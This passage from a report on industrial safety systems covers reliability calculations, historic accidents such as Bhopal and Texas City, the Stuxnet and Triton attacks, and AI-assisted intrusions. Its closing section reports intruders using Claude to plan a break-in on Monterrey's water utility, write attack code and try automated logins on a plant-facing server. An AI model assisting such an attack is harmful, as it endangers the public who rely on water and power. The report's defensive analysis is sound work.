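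CERT Polska also thinks that a language model wrote part of the destructive program used against a manufacturing company that day. That part was meant to save time but ran more slowly than a simpler method would have. This is slight evidence that attackers coming in from outside were already using AI in 2025, though the example gives little reason to think it was useful to them.

### Delay, detection and fewer attackers

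Separating a control network mostly gives the defender time that an exposed water controller would not, and none of these cases suggests that it makes the network unreachable. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant spent 11 days exploring before they did any damage, and at the larger plant the suspicious activity began nine months before the attack.

Firewalls delay intruders, but the delay helps only if the owner has somebody to read the alerts. Control networks should be easier to monitor than office networks, since a pump and its controller exchange much the same messages every day, and NIST recommends using that regularity to spot intruders. The smaller plant, however, did not notice its intrusion until the turbine stopped.

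Separation also reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack. Activist groups have repeatedly targeted exposed devices, where modest effort can produce an embarrassing screenshot. Crossing from an office network to a control network has taken more patience and knowledge of the plant. The United States blamed the Ukrainian attack on Russian military intelligence, and The Record reports that the wider Polish attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service. However, four attacks are too few to establish a pattern and, as with vetting, attempts that ended early go unrecorded.

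Still, the cases fit BlueDot Impact's view that much of the protection comes from the difficulty of such attacks. The 2026 campaigns that used AI matter here because an AI that explored a plant's network in an afternoon would leave the defender far less time. One-way links are the exception, since they don't depend on the attacker being slow or unskilled. But they also prevent the owner from controlling the plant remotely, which is often the reason for connecting it.

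## Automatic safety systems and the reliability they promise

A one-way link stops commands from outside, but the people and programs that run a plant from inside can still make a dangerous mistake. The remaining defence is a safety system, which measures the process and acts when a reading passes a limit. Engineers have calculated the reliability of these systems since at least the 1970s, so they come with an estimate of how often they will fail, unlike background checks or firewalls. Engineers make that estimate by assuming that parts fail by chance, but an intruder can make them fail on purpose.

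### From the sensor to the valve

IEC (2022), the commission that writes international standards for electrical equipment, gives the example of a pressure vessel that needs protection from bursting. A valve must open within two seconds once the pressure inside reaches 2.6 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and a logic solver sends a signal if the reading reaches that limit. The valve, which engineers call the final element, opens on that signal and lets the pressure out, whether an operator, an intruder or an AI system caused it to rise.

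The vessel's ordinary control system uses parts very similar to those in the safety system, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015). A controller constantly reads a pressure sensor and adjusts the feed to keep the pressure near its target. The safety system may do nothing for years and then have to work once. It needs its own sensor, logic and valve because the emergency may well begin with a failure of the ordinary ones. Many designs also use power to hold the safety valve in its normal position, so the valve moves to its safe position if a cable is cut.

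On the power grid, protection relays do the same job. When a line falls to the ground, the current in it usually surges. The relay compares the measured current with its settings, and a circuit breaker opens to isolate the line. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how other automatic equipment may then route power around the fault to keep as many customers supplied as possible.

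When the vessel's valve opens, the owner loses some production, but when a relay opens a breaker, the people supplied by that line can lose power. A relay that acts without cause therefore does a small amount of the harm that a grid operator is trying to prevent.

### Devices that no command can reach

A logic solver can be a set of electromechanical switches or a small computer. A computer can test itself, record what happened and accept new settings without rewiring. But anyone who can change its program can also change the pressure at which the valve opens, or stop the valve from opening at all.

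A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel overcomes the spring and opens the valve. A purely mechanical valve has no program, cable or network connection, so nobody can disable it without going to the vessel. A fuse similarly protects an electrical circuit by melting when the current is too high.

These devices also have limits. Purdue University teaches engineers to count a relief valve as protection only if it is large enough for the hazard, has a record of reliable service and is tested regularly. A relief valve also protects only against excess pressure. A spring-loaded valve cannot detect too much chlorine in drinking water, which takes an instrument and usually some electronics to act on the reading.

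### The probability of failure on demand

A safety system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not act when needed. Because the system is idle most of the time, some faults go unnoticed. For example, a valve that has rusted shut looks much like one that works. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures and test the system at regular intervals to find them.

Let λ be the rate of such failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden fault is practically zero. After t hours it is about λt, as long as that number is small. An emergency could come at any point between tests, so the useful figure is the average of λt from 0 to T:

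PFD ≈ λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same result from downtime in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. A fault that occurs at a random time stays hidden, on average, for half the test interval.

If λ for the whole chain is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chain has one dangerous hidden failure about every 57 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the probability of failure on demand is about 0.0088, so the system would fail in roughly 1 of every 114 emergencies. The standard's full formula, which the 61508 Association (2024) sets out, also includes repair time and the faults that the equipment detects by itself. An eight-hour repair adds little to the 4,380 hours for which an average fault stays hidden.

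Now suppose the owner installs two complete channels, each able to relieve the pressure alone. Both must fail before the vessel is in danger. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out of action t hours after a test is about (λt)², and the average is:

PFD ≈ (λT)²/3

This gives about 0.0001, an 86-fold improvement. The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring the single-channel figure would give, because the owner tests both channels on the same day. Both are therefore least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. A general formula from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology extends the calculation to more channels.

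### Common-cause failure

Two safety channels in the same plant are rarely independent. In a common-cause failure, one event or defect disables several safeguards that engineers had counted as independent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that share one connection to the process. If solids plug the connection, neither sensor can detect high pressure. The same thing would happen if a technician miscalibrated both sensors.

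Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause, such as the technician's mistake, from the "coupling factor", which is whatever the parts share that exposes them all to it. This can be a design, location, maintenance team or piece of software.

The usual way to put this into the calculation dates from 1975. It uses a number, β, for the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause and therefore disable the other channel too. For two channels:

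PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 10 per cent, the independent part is about 0.00008 and the shared part about 0.00088, for a total of 0.00096. Duplication has made the system 9 times as reliable, rather than 86. A third channel would help very little, because it would reduce the total only to about 0.00088. The owner would do better to test more often, or to buy the second channel from a different manufacturer and have different people maintain it.

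The reliability of a duplicated system depends heavily on β, which is hard to know. The international standard offers a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and procedures. The answers produce a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. At 1 per cent, the second channel in this example would improve reliability 47-fold. A 1987 checklist allowed β to reach 30 per cent, which would reduce the improvement to about threefold. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. A high reliability figure for a duplicated system may therefore depend heavily on how someone answered the checklist.

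### Safety integrity levels

Two standards turn these probabilities into requirements. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both use safety integrity levels, or SILs. For systems that rarely have to act, the levels are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
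|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A SIL applies to a particular safety function, such as opening the valve at 2.6 bar, not to the whole plant. IEC requires SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150 for its pressure vessel. The single channel calculated above achieves 114, which is within the SIL 2 band but below the target. Testing it every nine months instead of every twelve would meet the target. The duplicated system with a β of 10 per cent just reaches SIL 3.

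Meeting the numerical target is only part of the requirement. The formulas describe random failures, in which parts wear out. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a software error or a botched modification, and will recur until someone corrects the mistake. IEC says integrity levels exist because of these failures. The standards therefore also regulate how companies specify, design, check and change a safety system. An earlier edition of IEC 61511 states that protection against systematic failure "cannot usually be quantified" (IEC (2003)).

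IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44 per cent to the specification and another 21 per cent to design, installation or commissioning, so nearly two-thirds had causes that were present before the equipment entered service. Changes made later accounted for a further 20 per cent. The sample is small and includes only systems that went wrong, so it gives no failure rate. But the study suggests that calculating reliability from wear alone will make a safety system look more reliable than it is.

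### Multiplying the layers

A plant rarely depends on one safeguard. Engineers estimate the protection from several with a method called layers of protection analysis, which *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes. The engineer picks one accident and estimates how often the upset that could start it occurs, then lists the independent layers that could stop it and assigns each a probability of failure on demand. Multiplying the upset's frequency by all those probabilities gives the expected frequency of the accident. If that is higher than the company will tolerate, the engineer adds a layer or makes the upset less frequent.

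Suppose the vessel's pressure rises too high once in ten years. An alarm sounds, but the operator fails to correct the problem 1 time in 10. The safety system and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real plant, but engineers use similar ones. AIChE uses 1 in 100 for a relief valve in preliminary calculations, while published and industry figures range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

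Suppose instead that an intruder causes the upset, also once in ten years, and disables the alarm and the safety system at the same time.

| | Chance upset | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator's response to the alarm fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safety system fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Chance upsets cause one accident per million years, and the intruder causes one per thousand years. The plant's equipment is no more likely to fail by chance than before, but the intruder is a common cause of failure for two layers that the calculation treated as independent. Without the relief valve, each of these intrusions would cause an accident, one every ten years.

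An intruder would need to succeed only once in 10,000 years to cause as many accidents as all the chance upsets combined. If AI made successful intrusions ten times as frequent, the accidents they cause would also be ten times as frequent, but the relief valve would still stop 99 out of 100.

The method has rules against counting safeguards as independent when they are not. Purdue University teaches that an engineer may count the operator only once, however many alarms there are. The operator also needs a proper alarm in a room that is always staffed, training in how to respond, and about 20 minutes to do so. But these rules cover accidental failures of equipment and people, so an alarm can meet all of them and still depend on a computer that an intruder controls.

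Wright and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, found that the standard method overlooks failures caused by cyberattacks. Analysts often discard a scenario that needs several independent failures at once because their combined probability is tiny, but an attacker can cause them all together. Wright and colleagues recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach digitally, and using historical failure rates only for the rest.

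They also warn that deliberate attacks are hard to assign probabilities to. A plant can count its past upsets but may have no attacks on record, so "once in ten years" is a much weaker estimate for an intruder than for chance upsets. The comparison is best used to identify which layers would be left after an attack, and in this example there is one.

### Putting the worst outcome beyond software's reach

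Idaho National Laboratory has developed a design method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It began in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money, according to Oberhaus (2025) in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*. Researchers there had spent years finding and closing weaknesses in energy systems and had concluded that nobody could close them all, so they wanted a physical backstop.

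Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* assumes that a network targeted by a skilled and determined attacker "can and will be penetrated". Freeman and colleagues go further, telling the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford whatever expertise the job requires. The usual worry about AI is that it will give intruders this knowledge and expertise, but a design that holds up under these assumptions already allows for intruders who have both.

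The owner's engineers and security staff first list the events that would be catastrophic for the organisation and could happen through its computers. They rank these events by severity, without estimating how likely an attempt is. Then they map the equipment, suppliers and procedures behind the worst ones and work out what an attacker would need. Finally, they look for engineering changes that would make those events impossible to cause by computer.

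Freeman and colleagues illustrate that last step with a storage tank. An intruder who takes over the controller for the pump that fills the tank could make it overflow. To prevent this, a separate float switch inside the tank physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid rises too far. The intruder can still send the controller any command, but cannot overfill the tank by computer alone. The switch would also prevent an overflow caused by an AI system that the owner had put in charge of the pump, or by an operator who believed a false reading.

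Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three ways to use physical mechanisms. A mechanism can replace a digital function, work alongside it as a backup, or set a limit that the digital controls cannot exceed. They also recommend simpler equipment where it is adequate. For example, an engineer might choose a motor drive that a technician sets by hand, using switches on the device, over one that needs configuration software.

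Large companies have tried the method, starting with Florida Power and Light as the first test case. Oberhaus reports more than 35 engagements with major American utilities and defence sites. At one gas company, a study covering thousands of miles of pipeline narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. But Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory and gives no measurements of how much harm the resulting changes would prevent. The number of engagements is also small compared with the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States alone.

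Installing physical controls much faster may be hard. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that these controls are difficult to scale because engineers often design them for one specific situation. Owners also have limited money and staff to install them. Each change can create a new risk. For example, a float switch can stick and stop a pump that a town needs. Where a physical barrier is impossible or undesirable, Freeman and colleagues turn to measures that help the owner notice, contain and recover from an attack.

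Those measures matter most where the main danger is a loss of supply. A float switch can prevent an overflow, but it cannot keep water moving if an intruder turns the pump off. Relief valves and fuses have the same limitation because they protect people and equipment by releasing pressure or cutting off current. A chemical plant can usually accept a shutdown, but a waterworks or power grid has to keep supplying its customers. If an intruder cuts the supply, the owner may need crews who can drive out and restore it by hand, as the Ukrainian companies had in 2015.

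## How safety systems have failed in accidents and attacks

The reliability formulas assume that the owner keeps a safety system switched on, tests it and repairs any faults the tests reveal. Investigators of major accidents have repeatedly found owners who did none of these things.

### Safeguards out of service

At its pesticide plant in Bhopal, Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank. The pressure rose until a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons of the chemical escaped into the poor neighbourhoods around the plant, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

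The plant was well protected on paper. *Rethinking Bhopal* lists the safeguards that Union Carbide's head of health and safety read out at a press conference the following March. A refrigeration unit kept the liquid at about 0 °C, and an alarm sounded at 11 °C. Operators could move contaminated liquid to an empty tank. If gas still escaped, there was a scrubber to neutralise it and a flare tower to burn it.

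That night the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare were all out of use. Union Carbide's investigation, quoted on the campaign page *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, found that the plant had put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, that the flare was down for maintenance and that the liquid was at 15 to 20 °C. That was above the alarm's setting, so the alarm could not have given a useful warning. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* that the flare had been out of service for about three months. A water curtain, meant to react with escaping gas, was too small for the release.

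The safety valve did work, relieving the pressure in the tank, but the gas it released killed about 2,000 people within a short time according to HSE, or close to 3,800 according to the National Research Council. Estimates of the number of people who suffered lasting harm or died early range from 100,000 to 200,000.

An analyst who gave the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare a 1 in 10 chance of failure each, and treated them as independent, would have expected all three to fail together 1 time in 1,000. That night they were certain to fail together, and the plant's staff had the information to know it. The plant was not making the chemical at the time, and its managers had run down the protective equipment while the tanks were still full. This affected all three systems, and no wear-and-tear calculation includes it.

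Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately put water into the storage tank at Bhopal, while Indian investigators blamed careless pipe-washing. Keeping the stored liquid cold and having a working scrubber would have reduced the harm in either case, but neither safeguard was in place.

### Instruments that gave no warning

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control-room display showed 7.9 feet. The CSB, the US government board that investigates chemical accidents, found that technicians had calibrated the level sensor for the wrong liquid density. The separate high-level alarm also failed, and the glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read.

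The liquid spilled from the top of the tower into a pipe leading down to three relief valves. The valves opened, as they should have, and sent the liquid to a 1950s drum whose chimney was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 1:20. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the drum, and injured 180 others.

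The layered calculation for a pressure vessel counts a relief valve that opens as a success. The valve protects the vessel, but someone still has to deal with whatever comes out of it, as Texas City and Bhopal showed. BP had plenty of warning before the Texas City accident. The CSB documented eight serious incidents involving the same drum between 1994 and 2004, and in six of them a vapour cloud formed at or near ground level but did not ignite.

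The tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level, so it depended on instruments and the people reading them. An earlier safety review had judged that overfilling was not a credible accident because the tower had a level sensor and an alarm. But BP never put those instruments on its list of critical equipment, and investigators found no record of work on the sensor in the previous five years. The operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

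A petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, overflowed on 11 December 2005 despite having an automatic shutdown. *Buncefield*, a report by the regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes the failure. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. and kept showing the same level while petrol flowed in. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate switch, higher up the tank, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it failed, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol began pouring from the tank's roof.

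The switch at Buncefield had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in its working position. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. A routine test, meant to reveal hidden faults, then left the switch inoperable.

More than 250,000 litres of fuel escaped. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the vapour, and someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday beside an almost empty industrial estate. The walls around the tanks then leaked fuel and firefighting foam into the groundwater.

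The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. The emergency stop button on their screens had never been connected to anything, and several of them did not know this. Every member of the control-room staff could also change the alarm settings. The COMAH Competent Authority does not blame this access-control lapse for the accident, but an intruder with a stolen login could have used it.

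### A flood that disabled the backups

The operators of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had far better equipment, and at first it worked. When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The plant lost its outside power supply, and its emergency diesel generators started. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant needed power from the generators to cool it.

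About 50 minutes later, a tsunami of around 14 metres hit the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. Water flooded the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, and the basements that housed generators, switchgear and batteries. Only one of the site's 13 generators kept supplying power. That generator saved reactors 5 and 6, but the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

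The backup systems at Fukushima Daiichi failed together because they shared basements. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated the figure as hypothetical and commissioned further study. Japan's parliamentary commission of inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government.

Reactor 1 also suffered from a safety feature. It had a cooling system that could run without pumps. The designers had assumed that a loss of control power might mean a broken pipe, so they had the loss trigger a signal to close the system's valves and seal the reactor off. When the flood disabled the batteries, the valves began to close and cut off most of the cooling. Designing equipment to move to a safe position when the power fails works only if the designer has guessed correctly which position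 will be safe.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, though the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation exposure. The evacuation was much deadlier. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 deaths linked to the disruption the disaster caused, many of them among elderly people moved from hospitals and care homes.

### Protection that worked while the grid collapsed

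Spain and Portugal lost their whole mainland grid at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Spain's government reported that it found no sign of a cyberattack. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, later published the investigators' findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

A grid has to hold both its frequency and its voltage steady. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down.

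In the half hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France noticed the grid oscillating. They cut exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillation but raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection near Granada disconnected a transformer, and with it 355 megawatts of generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further, and the protection at other plants disconnected them in turn. Within 27 seconds of the transformer's disconnection, the last link to France was also lost.

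Both countries had a last defence called load shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers to save supply for the rest. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported two months after the blackout that load shedding had acted as designed on its own network. The operator had an obvious interest in saying so, but the European panel later confirmed it for both countries. However, the scheme's designers had built it for falling frequency caused by too little generation, and the problem here was high voltage. Cutting off customers does not cure high voltage and can make it worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage.

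Not all the protection worked correctly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report, says that some generators disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, and that some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. Operators could also have lowered the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, but they had to switch them by hand, and about 42 per cent of that capacity was disconnected when the voltage rose sharply.

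Recovery in Spain and Portugal took much longer than the six hours that Ukrainian crews needed in 2015. Engineers tried and failed to restart several Spanish regions from local power stations, so they had to supply them from neighbouring areas, with help from France and Morocco. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The French lines would not have helped if the rest of Europe had also lost power.

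Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, which lasted ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared total deaths with a forecast based on earlier years. It found about 167 more deaths than expected in Spain by the second day after the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147, but with a range that included zero. Over the full week, the Spanish excess can't be distinguished from chance, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days early. The estimated toll is still much higher than the official count.

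### Two attacks that reached protective equipment

The Stuxnet worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment between about 2009 and 2010 by damaging centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant. The plant had an air gap, valves that could isolate a failing centrifuge, and staff who watched the readings. The worm ran centrifuges at damaging speeds while staff in the control room saw normal readings. Ralph Langner, a German security analyst who analyzed the worm, found that an earlier version had targeted the protective valves.

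No official investigation has given a full account of Stuxnet. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. No injuries have been reported, and Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. Stuxnet controlled what the staff saw, so their vigilance was useless. Texas City's operators had also been misled by what they saw, though by accident.

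In 2017 intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed a program called Triton on the controllers of a safety system that protected human lives. The plant shut down in June and again in August. Staff mistook the first shutdown for an equipment fault and restarted the plant while the intruders were still in the network. After the second shutdown they called in investigators, who found the program. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and said the program had caused a fault that triggered both emergency shutdowns.

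The Triton attack showed that intruders can change the instructions of safety controllers over a network, even when the controllers are separate equipment with their own job. A physical key on the controllers can block such changes, but the manufacturer said that someone had left it in the position that allows them. As with the padlock at Buncefield, people had not properly used a physical safeguard, but this time an intruder took advantage.

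The absence of physical harm in the Triton attack shows that one fail-safe design coped with one flawed intrusion, but it is hard to draw wider conclusions from it. The controllers compare their processors with each other, and they stopped the plant in August when that comparison failed. The earlier pressure vessel example assumed that an intruder would always succeed in disabling the safety system. Triton suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic for intruders who make mistakes.

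But the plant probably escaped damage because of those mistakes. FireEye, the security company that investigated, judged that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. If so, a program without those errors would have gone unnoticed, and the plant would have kept running with a safety system that might not act when needed. A disabled safety system doesn't cause an explosion on its own, and we don't know whether the intruders also meant to create the dangerous conditions. Nor did anyone test whether the plant's relief valves would have been enough. An owner can't infer from one attack, halted by a software error, how often future attacks will end in a shutdown. Triton's outcome is less reassuring if AI or other tools help attackers find their errors beforehand.

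### Whether accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow attributed such accidents to the systems' design but did not claim they would be common. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the others.

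A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why aircraft carriers and air traffic control had very few disasters when they seemed likely to have them constantly. The researchers credited ample backup, leaders who put safety first, junior staff with the authority to stop an operation, and constant training and study of near misses. They called such places high-reliability organisations.

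In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, whose funding and priority should have favoured the Berkeley view. He found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow. Sagan later described ways that adding backups can make a system less safe. One is that people become less careful when they believe something else will catch their mistakes. Buncefield closely fits this pattern. Supervisors there filled tanks until an alarm sounded, relying on the switch because the gauge was unreliable and on the gauge when the switch was out of order.

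The Berkeley researchers, though, have the better explanation for most of the accidents here. Perrow himself later blamed Bhopal on managers who had not tried very hard to run a safe plant, and no subtle interaction defeated the safeguards there. Texas City and Buncefield had repeated warnings, exhausted staff and known but unrepaired faults. Better organisations could have prevented all three accidents with ordinary maintenance.

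Fukushima only partly fits Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems. Complexity isn't needed to explain the danger of putting generators in a basement near the sea, and TEPCO had its own estimate of the tsunami's size. The valves that cut off reactor 1's cooling are much closer to what Perrow had in mind, because they were a protective feature that did harm in a situation their designers had not imagined.

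The Iberian blackout fits Perrow's theory best. Operators made one problem worse while fixing another, each disconnection made the next more likely, and the collapse was over before anyone could have discussed it. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that conditions on the day "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Spanish wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage if the rules had required it, and the grid operator had been waiting for approval to change those rules.

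The dispute between Perrow's followers and the Berkeley researchers is hard to settle with more cases, because each side can explain almost any outcome. Berkeley researchers can say that an organisation that had an accident was not highly reliable, while Perrow's followers can say that one with decades of safe operation will still have an accident. The theories' recommendations are easier to compare. Owners should spend on maintenance and staff if Bhopal is typical, but make systems simpler or slower to fail if the Iberian blackout is.

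Neither theory was designed to account for someone deliberately causing an accident. Good maintenance and alert staff would probably have caught Triton in June instead of August, but they would have helped less against Stuxnet, which showed staff false information. Perrow's 1984 warning about added safeguards applies well to attacks, because a programmable safety controller on a network gives an intruder another device to attack.

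### The occasions when safety systems worked

Like the vetting cases, these cases were chosen because something went wrong. Governments investigate disasters, but when a safety system shuts off a pump in time, the only record is a line in a maintenance log.

The Iberian grid had survived an earlier emergency on 24 July 2021, when it lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour. According to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage.

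The accident reports also don't cover what owners changed afterwards. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that companies, industry bodies and regulators had satisfied 25 of the 26 recommendations from Texas City by March 2025. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers off the site and later required blast-resistant ones during maintenance periods, and nobody died when it exploded in 2018. The remaining recommendation would require companies to review the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions, which had mattered a great deal at Texas City.

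The best public data on failure rates come from US nuclear plants, which have to report failures and test their equipment on a schedule. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory compiled figures for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using data mostly from 1998 to 2002. Emergency diesel generators failed to start about 5 times in 1,000, and failed during their first hour of running about another 3 times in 1,000. The commission's guidance is for plants to keep their generators at least 95 or 97.5 per cent reliable, depending on the plant. That allows 50 or 25 failures in 1,000 attempts, so the generators failed no more than a third as often as the guidance allows.

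A real emergency can last longer than an hour. At the laboratory's figure of about 0.0008 failures for each further hour, a generator has about a 2.6 per cent chance of failing at some point in a full day. Most of the data also come from planned tests, when the plant is dry and its staff are ready. Nor are failures always independent. Fukushima lost the use of 12 generators within minutes, whereas two generators that each fail 8 times in 1,000 would fail together only about 6 times in 100,000 if their failures were independent.

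The equipment that stops a nuclear reactor is even more reliable. Using records from 1984 to 1995, the Idaho researchers estimated that the automatic shutdown system in reactors of the common Westinghouse design would fail about 2 times in 100,000, which is within the band for SIL 4. The whole system never failed in those years, so they based the estimate on failures of its parts.

Data that start after February 1983 leave out the best American example of a common-cause failure in the automatic shutdown system. That month, the Salem plant in New Jersey, which has Westinghouse reactors, failed to shut down automatically twice in four days. Either of two circuit breakers could have stopped the reactor, but both stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, and after the first failure they did not realise that the automatic system had failed. Leaving Salem out is defensible because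 plants modified their breakers afterwards.

Well-maintained safety systems can meet demanding targets against chance failures, but a neglected one may fall far short. At Buncefield, another busy petrol tank ran without a working high-level switch for at least nine months. Over a year that includes those months, the switch's probability of failure on demand was at least 0.75. SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, allows no more than 0.1.

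The nuclear figures support the claim that safeguards hold against accidents, but they don't measure how well safeguards hold against an intruder with AI. No comparable data exist for attacks, because hardly any safety system is known to have faced a capable intruder.

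## Attackers who use AI from outside

In January 2026, intruders using commercial AI models broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. They tried to move from that network to the systems that run the utility's equipment, but failed. Few public cases show in such detail what AI contributes to an attack on critical infrastructure, or what stopped the attack.

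### A password in Monterrey

The utility was one target in a campaign against nine Mexican federal, state and municipal agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The intruders stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Researchers at Gambit Security, who published details of the campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to help investigate the attack on the utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

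According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruders had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and correct the programs. They had OpenAI's GPT models process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. Developing the programs took hours instead of the usual days or weeks.

The intruders had apparently not set out to attack industrial equipment and showed little knowledge of it, but Claude supplied that knowledge. Within hours of the break-in to the office network, Claude had found a server that connected the office to the plant's systems and identified it as important. It then made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruders had got into the plant's controls.

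The access control that held was minimal, because the login required only a single password. A password can still be a strong barrier. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords of 12 random letters and digits, so a program making a million guesses a second for a year would have roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of finding the right one. Better AI would not improve those odds, but it would help an intruder find a password that somebody chose carelessly or saved on an office computer the intruder already controls. This utility's password evidently wasn't easy to guess, but other utilities may have weaker ones.

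The intruders bypassed the rules about the utility's own staff and found the server connecting office and plant despite the division between the two. Dragos says the platform behind the login could both monitor and control industrial equipment. The attack never tested the controllers or any safety systems further in, so nobody knows what a correct guess at the login would have led to.

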